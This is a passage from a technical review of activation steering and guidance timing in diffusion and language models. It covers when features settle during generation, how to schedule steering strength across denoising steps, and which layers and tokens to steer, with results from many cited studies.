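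The measured position of a window also depends on how "settled" is defined. When Khilar allowed up to 5 per cent of restarts to switch between a vehicle class and an animal class, the median noise level at which such pairs settled was 2.2. Allowing up to 20 per cent raised it to 5.3. The order in which pairs settled was more stable, with vehicle–animal pairs settling at 1.8 to 2.5 times the noise level of animal–animal pairs.

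Another definition treats a feature as fixed when the distribution of all samples splits into separate peaks. In the two-cluster example, this happens at a noise level just under 10, when the best guess about a single sample is still wrong 16 per cent of the time. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) notes that this definition has two versions, because new peaks can appear before the original one becomes unstable. Windows also vary between models. DDPM, an older CIFAR-10 model, separated the classes at only 0.8 times the noise level expected from its training data, even after Khilar corrected for how often the model generated each class.

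### Windows in mathematical reasoning

Li and colleagues applied the truncation test to chains of thought from three small models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks, cut every response at a series of points, and generated 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next.

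On the MATH benchmark, such windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of Llama's responses, 30.2 per cent of Phi-3's and 16.6 per cent of Qwen's. In the other responses, the answer was either predictable from the start or became predictable more gradually.

Responses with a window were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points (Qwen on AQuA, a set of algebra questions) to 73 (Llama on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions). Question difficulty could explain much of this gap, although Li and colleagues write that windows "result in" lower accuracy. On an easy question, a model reaches the same correct answer on almost every attempt, so the chance of repeating it is already high at the first cut and cannot rise by 0.5. Windows can appear only on questions the model might have answered differently, and it makes more mistakes on those questions anyway.

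### Is the window the best time to intervene?

Suppose we push a partly generated image once and then let the model run normally. Before the window, the image's current state has little influence on the feature, and the noise still to come will usually outweigh a small push. During the window, the same push can change the feature. After the window, it will alter only details. To change the feature then, we would have to move the image most of the way to another cluster, or add enough noise to return it to a point before the window and regenerate. In text, the equivalent of adding noise is to delete the deciding words and everything after them, then regenerate.

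This makes the window look like the cheapest time to push, but the answer depends on how we measure cost. In the two-cluster example, take a sample at −10 and ask how far we must move it to give it a 90 per cent chance of ending near +10:

| Noise level | Distance | Distance as a multiple of the normal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 109 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 |

The normal spread is the standard deviation of noisy samples from one cluster. Relative to that spread, the push is smallest at a noise level of 10, in the middle of the window, but in absolute terms it is smallest at the end. A late push also requires knowing where the other cluster is, which for an image would mean already having a replacement picture.

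The example involves a single push, whereas guidance acts over many steps. Handke and colleagues measured when classes settle in EDM2-XS, a small ImageNet model, and compared this with the best ranges for guidance. The range with the best FID came mostly after the class had settled, so guidance there mainly refined details within the class. Guidance in the range with the best DINOv2 score affected the class more and made it settle earlier. The FID result shows that the best time to improve a picture can fall outside the window in which its class settles. Because the model had the class label from the start in both cases, the comparison does not show the best time to change a class.

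Khilar came closer to testing a change of class. EDM generates some classes too often, and Khilar corrected this by adding a small push towards the rarer ones at every step. In a toy problem with six clusters, Khilar also applied the push only early, above a chosen noise level, or only late, below it. At one such level, the early push alone achieved 79 per cent of the full effect and the late push alone 43 per cent. Khilar attributes this to early states being only loosely tied to any class, whereas a late push can only shift samples between classes that are still possible.

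On CIFAR-10, the full correction reduced the class imbalance from 0.134 to 0.076. Correcting only above a noise level of 2.4 left it at 0.130, and correcting only below that level left it at 0.138. Khilar considers this result inconclusive because it comes from one random seed and the effect was smaller than the measurement noise. Regeneration can suggest which noise levels to try, but finding the level where a given dose has the most effect requires applying that dose at each one and comparing the results.

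## How should a limited amount of steering be spread over the steps?

The simplest way to steer a diffusion language model is to apply the same strength at every step. For instance, *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added the same feature direction at each of 30 denoising steps in DREAM and LLaDA. Uniform steering wastes effort if some steps influence the attribute we want much more than others do. Zhou and colleagues worked out the best way to divide the steering in an idealised case, then tried an approximate version on four diffusion language models.

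### The best schedule when effects and costs are known

Suppose that steering at step t with strength a(t) increases the attribute by s(t) · a(t) and reduces quality by ½ · c(t) · a(t)². Doubling the strength at a step then doubles the gain in the attribute but quadruples the loss of quality.

The square arises because Zhou and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far steering moves the model's probabilities from their normal values. The divergence is zero without steering and is never negative, so it starts out flat and then curves upwards as steering increases. If a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, raising one from 50 to 51 per cent gives a divergence of 0.0002, and raising it to 52 per cent gives 0.0008, four times as much. The divergences of the separate steps add up to the divergence of the whole run.

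We want the largest total effect, Σ s(t) · a(t), for a fixed budget B = ½ Σ c(t) · a(t)². A little extra strength at step t raises the effect in proportion to s(t) and the cost in proportion to c(t) · a(t). If one step gave more effect per unit of cost than another, we could gain by moving some of the budget there. In the best schedule, s(t) / (c(t) · a(t)) is therefore the same at every step we steer, which means:

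best a(t) = λ · s(t) / c(t)

The constant λ sets the overall level so that the schedule uses up the budget. Putting this back into the formulas for effect and cost gives the totals for the best schedule and for a uniform one:

best effect = √(2B · Σ s(t)²/c(t))

uniform effect = Σ s(t) · √(2B / Σ c(t))

(best effect / uniform effect)² = Σ(s²/c) · Σc / (Σs)² = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of s(t)/c(t), meaning its standard deviation divided by its average, with each step weighted by c(t). If s(t)/c(t) is the same at every step, CV is zero and uniform steering is the best choice.

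Take a run of four steps with effects of 4, 1, 1 and 0 per unit of strength, where c = 1 at every step and the budget is 2. Each of these schedules uses the whole budget:

| Schedule | Strength at each step | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| Best | 1.89, 0.47, 0.47, 0 | 8.49 |
| First step only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Second step only | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

The mean and standard deviation of s/c are both 1.5, so CV is 1 and the squared gain is 2. The best schedule has 41 per cent more effect than the uniform one for the same cost, or the same effect for half the cost. Concentrating the steering on the wrong step is much worse than spreading it evenly.

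A high value of c can cancel the advantage of an influential step. If c were 4 at the first step and 1 at the others, the best schedule would steer the first three steps equally, and its gain over uniform steering would shrink to 8 per cent.

Now suppose that all four steps have an effect of 1 per unit of strength and we need a total effect of 4. Steering each step with a strength of 1 does 4 × ½ = 2 units of damage. Steering a single step with a strength of 4 does ½ × 16 = 8, four times as much, because the damage at each step grows faster than the effect.

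### Measuring when an attribute forms

To compute s(t) exactly, we would have to trace the effect of a change at step t through every later step to the finished text. Zhou and colleagues instead used the growth of the model's own features for the attribute as a proxy. They reason that steering should have the most influence while the model is still forming the attribute, but they have no proof of this.

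They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and picked the 20 features at each layer that best separated two kinds of text: positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, sports and business news for topic, and formal and informal writing for style. Each model generated 5,000 texts while the researchers recorded those features at every step. They kept only the texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the target attribute (for topic, 7 to 18 per cent of them) and averaged the recordings. They then divided the steps into equal blocks and calculated each block's share of the features' total growth, counting any decrease as zero.

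The timing varied widely by model and attribute. MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, generates text in 1,024 steps. Its topic features had completed half their growth by step 22, about 2 per cent of the way through, and its sentiment features by step 232, about 23 per cent. In DREAM, which has 7 billion parameters, no attribute's features grew until the last quarter of the run. DREAM's developers built it from an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it inherited a tendency to settle its tokens late.

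Attributes also differed in how sharply they formed. In MDLM, 71 per cent of the growth in topic features occurred in the first eighth of the run. The figure was 75 per cent in SEDD, which has the same architecture and training text but a different training objective. In LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, about 72 per cent of the growth for sentiment occurred in the first eighth, but only 27 to 35 per cent for topic and style. A schedule that suits one attribute or model can therefore be badly timed for another.

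Commitment can also be defined by the model's predictions instead of by feature growth. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, counts a token as committed at the step after which the model's prediction for it never changes. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the first step from which the final answer's probability stays above 0.5. In Lu's experiments with LLaDA, numbers settled first, after an average of 3.4 steps out of 32, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), and function words and punctuation (4.9 to 5.0). These times are early partly because Lu masked only 40 per cent of each text, so the model had the other 60 per cent as context from the start.

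### Adaptive, interval and uniform schedules

Zhou and colleagues used the growth measurements to set an *adaptive schedule*, which steers the block with the most growth at full strength and the other blocks in proportion to their growth. They compared this with uniform steering and with an interval schedule modelled on the guidance interval for images. The interval schedule steers at full strength in the shortest stretch containing 80 per cent of the growth and not at all outside it.

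For each task, they tried strengths from 1 to 20 and generated 200 texts at each. They measured control by a classifier's confidence that the text had the target attribute, and quality by perplexity and a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5. They chose the strength with the highest confidence among those that kept perplexity below 100 and fluency at or above half its normal value. The table gives confidence first and perplexity second, averaged over the three attributes, which were steered separately.

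| Model | Unsteered | Uniform | Interval | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% / 46.0 | 90% / 86.3 | 90% / 88.5 | 89% / 59.7 |
| SEDD | 33% / 48.1 | 98% / 83.8 | 97% / 67.7 | 89% / 48.9 |
| DREAM | 31% / 8.6 | 100% / 35.8 | 99% / 26.7 | 99% / 20.8 |

Perplexity was misleading for LLaDA because strong steering made the model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict. The model's fluency fell from 3.56 without steering to 2.56 under the uniform schedule, 2.64 under the interval schedule and 2.97 under the adaptive schedule. Confidence under these three schedules was 95, 92 and 85 per cent respectively.

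The adaptive schedule was clearly better on MDLM and DREAM, where it gave nearly equal control with much less damage to the text. On SEDD and LLaDA, it produced better text than uniform steering but lost some control. The loss was largest for sentiment on SEDD, where confidence fell from 97.2 per cent with uniform steering to 76.7 per cent with the adaptive schedule, and for style on LLaDA, where it fell from 87.4 to 69.8 per cent. In both cases the chosen adaptive strength was 19 or 20, at the top of the tested range. Stronger settings might have recovered the lost control, but the tests do not show how much they would have reduced text quality.

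Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedules at equal confidence, interpolating between the tested strengths, to separate quality from control. The adaptive schedule had better quality than uniform steering at 82 per cent of the comparison points, and better quality than the interval schedule at 72 per cent. The interval schedule had better quality than uniform steering at 67 per cent. Avoiding the less active steps therefore seems to help, and varying the strength within the active ones seems to help further.

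In the reverse comparison, at equal quality, the adaptive schedule gave higher confidence than uniform steering at only 47 per cent of the points. The two comparisons would agree if stronger steering always meant more control and worse text, but steering sometimes lowers perplexity. On SEDD, adaptive steering towards formal text about sports reduced it from 48.1 to 34.7. Matching on perplexity may therefore pair a weak setting of one schedule with a strong setting of another, which makes the 82 per cent less reliable as a general measure of the adaptive schedule's advantage.

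At the same nominal strength, the adaptive schedule had equal or better quality in 97.5 per cent of cases, but this comparison is even less informative about timing because the adaptive schedule also steers less in total. If one of eight blocks contains 71 per cent of the growth, the adaptive weights add up to 1/0.71, or about 1.4, whereas the uniform weights add up to 8.

The same problem affects the main test of the theory. The formula predicts that sharply timed attributes benefit most from an adaptive schedule. Zhou and colleagues ranked the three attributes in each model by how concentrated their growth was and by how much quality the adaptive schedule saved. The two rankings matched perfectly in three models and partly in DREAM, which would happen by chance about 0.7 per cent of the time. But they measured the savings at equal nominal strength, where a more concentrated schedule also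 delivers a smaller dose, so the rankings could match even if timing made no difference.

*Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares early and late use of a different technique, soft masking, over equal numbers of steps. Soft masking gives the model a blend of the mask and its current guesses at positions still unfilled. In models fine-tuned for this, using it in the first 80 per cent of steps improved performance much more than using it in the last 80 per cent. Both versions covered the middle 60 per cent, so the advantage came from using it in the first fifth of the run instead of the last fifth.

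### Steering several attributes at once

To make a text both positive and about sports, Zhou and colleagues add together the changes for the two attributes. This works best when the attributes use different features. Across 42 combinations of model, layer and attribute pair, the two attributes' sets of 20 features shared an average of 1.1 features, and in 20 of the combinations they shared none.

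Steering one attribute can change others even when each has its own features, because later layers can mix the features and because the attributes occur together in ordinary text. Steering SEDD towards positive sentiment alone raised the share of formal text from 58 to 90 per cent, while in MDLM the share barely changed, from 53 to 56 per cent. In MDLM, the shift in untargeted attributes reached 57 percentage points with uniform steering and 33 with the adaptive schedule. In the other models, the adaptive schedule reduced the shift by less or increased it.

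Attributes also need different strengths. The contrast between sports and business text is two to three times as large, per feature, as the contrast between positive and negative text, so equal strengths steer topic too strongly and sentiment too weakly. To correct this, Zhou and colleagues found the strength at which each attribute alone reached about 80 per cent on the classifier, then gave the most difficult attribute full strength and scaled the others down. For uniform steering in MDLM, topic received one sixth of the strength used for sentiment, and formality one third.

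This correction sometimes mattered more than the schedule. When the researchers steered MDLM towards positive, formal text, confidence in positive sentiment reached 32 per cent with uniform steering, 37 per cent with the adaptive schedule, and 78 per cent with uniform steering at corrected strengths. With the correction, confidence in formality fell slightly, from 68 to 65 per cent, and perplexity rose from 84.9 to 97.8.

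It also helps explain the adaptive schedule's failures on DREAM. In three of the four tasks with several attributes, another schedule produced better text. For positive text about sports, perplexity was 21.8 with uniform steering and 48.5 with the adaptive schedule. With corrected strengths, it was 17.9 with uniform steering and 13.3 with the adaptive schedule. Zhou and colleagues blame the short period in which DREAM forms its attributes, but too much topic steering seems to have been a large part of the problem. On SEDD, however, the correction raised the adaptive schedule's average perplexity by 10.6.

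When all three attributes were steered uniformly, one MDLM output included the phrase "with also the former rivals side and the stars for the replacement". In an adaptively steered output, a footballer said, "I am always hungry to go home", which is odd but grammatical. The adaptively steered output had a perplexity of 54, compared with 259 for the uniformly steered one.

### Do the assumptions hold?

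The formula treats s(t) and c(t) as fixed numbers, which is reasonable only when doses are small. In these experiments, a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the two kinds of text to each feature, and the tests used strengths up to 20. Classifier confidence also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so once early steering has raised it to 99, later steering can add almost nothing, even if it would have had a large effect on its own.

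This means the steps are not independent, and Lu found a second reason to think so. Lu re-masked a fifth of the tokens partway through a LLaDA run, let the model continue, and measured how much less accurately it recovered the original text. Re-masking at step 2 lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, 3.0 of which came from tokens Lu had not touched. In the middle of the run, almost all the lost accuracy came from the re-masked tokens themselves. An early change can therefore alter the text that later steps work on, which can change the effect of steering at those steps.

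The adaptive schedule sets the strength from feature growth alone, so it also assumes that c(t) changes slowly, which the theorem does not require. In Lu's tests, the total damage rose from about 1 point at step 0 to about 11 points between steps 15 and 18. Those tests masked tokens instead of adding to a feature, and they measured accuracy instead of the theorem's cost, so the figures are not measurements of c(t). Still, a tenfold change suggests that a schedule based on growth alone could steer too much where steering does the most harm. Applying the formula properly would require steering one block at a time, with a small dose, and measuring both the effect and the damage.

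A schedule also cannot help if the direction itself does not work. If s(t) is zero or negative at every step, it is best not to steer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming, that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. Without steering, 43 per cent of the model's programs passed their tests. Steering towards "correct" reduced this to 39 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to 30 per cent. In a later test with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 15 when only the positions that were still masked were steered, and 14 when every position was steered. Miglani and colleagues suggest that programs fail for many different reasons, so no single direction can repair them all.

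### Why early steering can work when early guidance does harm

Steering MDLM's topic at the very start of generation works well, but strong guidance at the start of image generation removes variety. These results are compatible because the researchers had different goals and measured different kinds of damage.

Steering a language model towards sports is meant to reduce variety in topic. But an image model asked for a bathroom should still produce different bathrooms, and FID and recall can detect a loss of variety among them. Zhou and colleagues scored each text separately for confidence, perplexity and fluency, so 200 nearly identical match reports could all score well. They also measured distinct word pairs and repetition, but left both out of their comparison of schedules.

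In principle, the theorem's penalty for steering includes lost variety, because the steered model's probabilities move further from normal if it keeps producing the same few texts. The adaptive schedule doesn't account for this because it ignores differences in the penalty between steps. If early steering makes the texts more alike, the penalty c(t) is higher at those steps, and the best strength there is lower than under the adaptive schedule.

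## At which layers does steering work best?

A schedule settles when to steer and how strongly, but not at which layer, and large language models have dozens of layers. Since every layer adds its results to the residual stream, adding a vector v at one layer changes the stream at the end of the model by:

total change = v + Σ (change in what each later layer adds)

No layers follow the last one, so adding v there acts directly on the next token's probabilities. An earlier edit passes through many more layers, which may strengthen v, turn it into something else, or cancel it by adding roughly −v. Attention can also carry the edit to other tokens, but only in layers after the edit. This suggests that steering should work best in the middle layers, where the activations already represent what the text is about and later layers can still use the change.

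Some direct evidence supports each part of this account. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one early layer towards happiness changed the residual stream there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the output stayed the same. Steering a range of layers produced a change that lasted to the output. In a vision-language model, *Line of Sight* (2025) erased the residual stream at all image tokens. This was catastrophic in early layers but had almost no effect on coherence after layer 12, presumably because the text tokens had already collected what they needed.

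*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking, when a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from the base model Llama-3.1-8B caused backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, but not in the base model itself. The vector barely raises the probability of words like "wait" directly, so its effect must come mainly from how the reasoning model's later layers process it. Vectors from later layers directly raised the probability of those words but steered less well.

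### Layer sweeps

A layer sweep repeats the same steering experiment at one layer after another. Depth in this table is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Behaviour | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | Honesty | 26 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | Compassion | 29 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | Honesty, compassion | 32 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | Backtracking | about 10 | 31% |
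| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Five of six personas | 20 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Six personas | 14 | 44% |

The first three rows come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told the models to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to counteract the instruction. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. With a fixed vector added at every token, Llama's honesty rose from 24 to 75 while its coherence fell from 94 to 89. Its compassion rose from 25 to 78, and coherence barely changed (88 to 87). In Qwen, honesty rose from 31 to 80 and compassion from 20 to 71, with coherence at 93 or above in both cases.

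These losses are small partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. Beyond layer 30 in Llama, strong compassion steering severely damaged coherence. Even at the chosen settings, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by about 13 points with honesty steering and 7 with compassion steering.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which cannot show whether the text stayed coherent.

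The last two rows come from *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), which studied personas such as "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". In the residual stream, amplifying a persona destroyed coherence at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing one. This may be another reason why Herbster and colleagues lost so little coherence, since they were steering models back towards their usual behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a per cent of normal for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Someone who tracks only coherence or only exam accuracy during a sweep can therefore pick a harmful setting.

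### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues computed separate steering vectors for the outputs of each layer's attention part and of the small network that follows it, then added each vector to the output it was computed from. Steering had a large effect only when applied to the attention outputs of the layers in the table. The attention part of each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and within those layers the same three heads contributed most to every persona.

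They then compared steering these three heads with steering the whole attention output or the residual stream. Because the same strength has a different effect at each site, they tried many strengths and averaged the best persona scores available at coherence levels of 80 or more. They amplified and suppressed each of the six personas, for 12 tests per model. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 tests on Qwen and 9 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were tests that amplified harmful traits, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better.

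Izawa and colleagues argue that the residual stream mixes the output of all earlier layers, so steering it also amplifies unrelated information. But in these models, the attention output is a plain sum over heads, which the model adds to the residual stream:

attention output = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … 

Here oᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is a fixed matrix. Adding a vector uᵢ to the output of head i changes the residual stream by exactly uᵢWᵢ. Steering three heads is therefore the same as steering the residual stream just after attention with a vector built only from those heads' contributions. Its advantage over ordinary steering at that point must come from a better direction. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads appeared in several layers, so the method may be harder to apply to those models.

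### Where a concept is easy to read

A full sweep is slow, so researchers often choose the layer where a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream, recognises the concept most accurately. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this shortcut on emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They measured probe accuracy at every layer, then steered at each one and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the output.

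| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (96%) | 20 (71%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (78%) | 15 (47%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (28%) | 19 (53%) |

In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector of equal size. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. That test used only 30 prompts and its margin of error just includes zero, but a larger sweep found an increase of 0.19 at the same layer. The word for the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. By layer 27, a probe can easily detect the emotion, but little computation is left for steering to influence.

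Reading accuracy isn't useless as a guide. Across layers, its correlation with the steering effect was between 0.36 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues tried to improve on it with a formula that also counts the remaining layers:

steering effect ∝ (probe accuracy − θ) × (layers remaining − τ)

A negative bracket counts as zero. The formula predicted the best steering layer exactly for Qwen and within one layer for Phi-4, but this is weak support because both constants were fitted separately for each model. For MiniCPM the prediction was off by nine layers, and no choice of constants could have fixed that. After layer 10, probe accuracy is below its peak and fewer layers remain, so the formula can never put the best steering layer later than the best reading layer. MiniCPM's best steering layer is also uncertain, since steering four of the model's layers together raised joy by only 0.02.

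Other studies also found that a layer can separate two kinds of example well and still be a poor place to steer. In Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues found that compassionate and dismissive responses were almost perfectly separable from early layers onwards, yet steering the earliest layers worked poorly. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a layer without a sweep. In three of five models, picking the layer that best separated the two kinds of example did worse than picking one at random. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at that layer reduced the average probability of the desired answer from 64.3 to 61.1 per cent.

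### Steering several layers at once

Wang and colleagues also steered four layers of the Qwen model together, which raised the probability of joy by 0.55. They call this a 26-fold advantage over layer 27, the best reading layer. However, they used the same coefficient at each layer, so the four-layer version received four times as much steering in total. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for a factor of about 7, and steering four layers instead of one accounts for the other 3.6. The factors of 26 and 7 are rough because both are relative to the effect at layer 27, which is 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero.

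Dividing the coefficient by four would not make the comparison exact, because the vectors can have different lengths at different layers and their directions also matter. If nothing changed between the layers, two pushes of length 1 would add up to a push of length √(2 + 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. That gives 2 if they point the same way, about 1.4 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. The difference of means at layer 20 also already includes whatever layer 10 contributed, so steering both layers by the full difference can count the same change twice.

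Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) showed in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* that steering more layers at full strength can quickly become harmful. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors at the useful layers had an average cosine of 0.65, so they mostly reinforced one another. For one trait, perplexity rose by more than 100 in 30 outputs with three layers at full strength, 261 with four and 624 with five. When they divided the strength by the square root of the number of layers, the same trait produced at most 17 such outputs in total. The total strength still grows with this correction, since five layers at 1/√5 strength add up to 2.2 times the single-layer strength.

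They also found that steering two layers together usually had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects. For joy, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in 8 of 12 pairs. The studies used different models and measures, and the result may depend on how close the behaviour already is to its maximum ("How does the effect change as steering gets stronger?").

A fairer comparison limits the damage instead of holding the coefficient constant. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) accepted only settings that kept perplexity below 1.5 times normal. Under that limit, Contrastive Activation Addition, the difference-of-means method, worked better when applied at several layers than at one in four of the five tests where both versions had an acceptable setting. On one set of toxic prompts, it reduced toxicity in Gemma-2-2B by 0.070 with several layers and 0.022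 with one. Neither version had an acceptable setting for reducing sycophancy. Saadatinia and colleagues argue that repeated pushes stop later layers from undoing the first push, which fits the fading effect in *Stories in Space*. They also warn that vectors pointing in conflicting directions can interfere, so their method selects features whose directions agree from layer to layer.

### Choosing the layer for each input

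The best layer can differ even between two prompts for the same model and behaviour. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 13 behaviours with multiple-choice questions and measured how steeply the preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. They compared the best fixed layer for each behaviour, found by a full sweep, with the best layer for each question, chosen in hindsight. Choosing by question improved the slope by an average of 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86 per cent in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

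In practice, the program must choose a layer before the results show which layer works. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt. This improved the average slope by 19 per cent in Llama and 12 per cent in Qwen. The share of questions on which steering worked in the right direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama, but only from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. The method also improved results on Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model.

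Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to several layers. For each yes-or-no question, they tried every set of three layers to find the best. Using another question's best layers gave worse results for all six traits in both models, so the differences between questions were not just noise. Their predictor, which needs only the prompt, achieved 93 per cent of the best possible improvement in Llama-3-8B and 65 per cent in Aya-Expanse-8B. Choosing three layers may be easier than choosing one, because many sets worked almost equally well.

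### Is a middle layer a good default?

The middle layers are a sensible place to start looking, but steering there without testing is hard to justify. The best layers in the two tables range from 31 to 71 per cent of depth. A common rule of thumb is to steer in the middle third, but four of the nine best layers fall slightly outside it. The exact midpoint can be much worse. In Llama-3.3-70B, the midpoint is layer 40, well past the point where strong compassion steering began to ruin the text.

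Some concepts need a very late layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) chose layers in Gemma-2-2B by how well each concept lined up with the model's output. The chosen layers worked better than the middle layer for all five families of concepts tested, and for one family the chosen layer was 24 of 26. In other models the choice hardly matters. For Qwen2.5-32B, every single-layer selection method that Nguyen and colleagues tried gave an average probability between 82.8 and 83.4 per cent, against 82.7 per cent without steering.

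Related models may share a good layer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is built on Qwen2.5, and its best layer was 20, the same as for most personas in Qwen2.5-7B. But the best layer also depends on how we steer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it moved from 18 to 20 when Wang and colleagues raised the strength from 0.08 to 0.12. A sweep should therefore use the strength and token positions planned for the final system. To keep the sweep small, Herbster and colleagues suggest testing mainly the middle layers on a few prompts, since the differences between layers are usually large enough to show up with so few.

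## Which tokens need steering, and must it continue to the end?

After choosing a layer, we must decide which tokens to steer there. A language model processes the whole prompt before it generates anything, so we can steer every prompt token, only the last one, every token the model generates, or a selection of them. Most methods steer every generated token, which is simple, but the total amount of steering then grows with the length of the answer.

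### How much steering different tokens can take

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tried four choices of which tokens to steer in two small chat models. They added a multiple of a steering vector to the chosen tokens and looked for the smallest multiple at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols. A larger language model judged the outputs, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 94 per cent of 102 examples.

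| Tokens steered | Limit in Gemma-2B-IT | Limit in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering more of the prompt's tokens lowers the limit. Steering the whole prompt instead of only its last token lowers it by a factor of 10 in Gemma and 16 in Llama. Steering the answer as well lowers it further, from 5 to 3.

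The number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation, though. The answers were up to 32 tokens long, yet each generated token could be steered as strongly as the single prompt token. At a strength of 50, the total is up to 1,600 across an answer, compared with 50 for the prompt token. The role of the tokens probably matters too. Steering the entire prompt leaves the later layers with no unaltered version of the question to work from, whereas the other two methods leave most or all of the prompt intact.

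The exact ties may be a coincidence, because Gao and colleagues needed only rough limits to set the range for other experiments. The 32-token cap also favours steering the generated tokens, because text that becomes incoherent after 100 tokens would still have counted as coherent.

### Steering only the beginning

If one prompt token can be steered strongly, steering that token alone might be enough. Zhu and Zhu tested this with *prefix steering*, which starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens. They compared prefixes of one and five tokens with steering to the end of the answer in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

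Three of the five tasks concerned the content or tone of the answer: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, and being polite. The other two concerned the last line of a maths solution, which had to give the answer either inside a box or in plain text. The capability score was exam accuracy for the first three tasks and maths accuracy for the other two. The experiments used two kinds of steering. One adds a vector in the usual way, and the other, called COAST, rotates the residual-stream vector to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length.

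Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it preserved more capability. Steering one token generally did the least damage, while steering five gave stronger control with some loss of capability. Full steering still had the strongest effect in some cases. When Zhu and Zhu tried a range of durations on OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix made the model refuse harmful requests only slightly more often and lowered its exam accuracy further.

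The formatting tasks are the best evidence that the effect can last. Steering ended within five tokens, but the model, which could generate up to 4,096 tokens, had to work through the problem before writing the line that was scored. To build the vector, Zhu and Zhu compared the model's state at the last prompt token with and without a written formatting instruction. Steering therefore imitated part of what the instruction does at that token.

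The written instruction worked well for boxed answers, but steering was better at producing plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

Full steering may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because the strengths tried were so far apart. For the additive method, Zhu and Zhu tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the model's activations. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 is too strong, testing values between them might narrow the performance gap.

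### Trading positions for strength

Stronger steering can partly make up for a short prefix. Zhu and Zhu derived a rule for how much stronger it has to be, based on how attention combines information.

For every token, each attention head computes a *key*, which helps determine how much weight the token receives, and a *value*, which is the information it contributes. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. If we add a vector r with strength λ to several tokens, the average shifts in proportion to λ times their combined weight. If we add r with strength β to only one of those tokens, it shifts in proportion to β times that token's weight. The two shifts are equal when:

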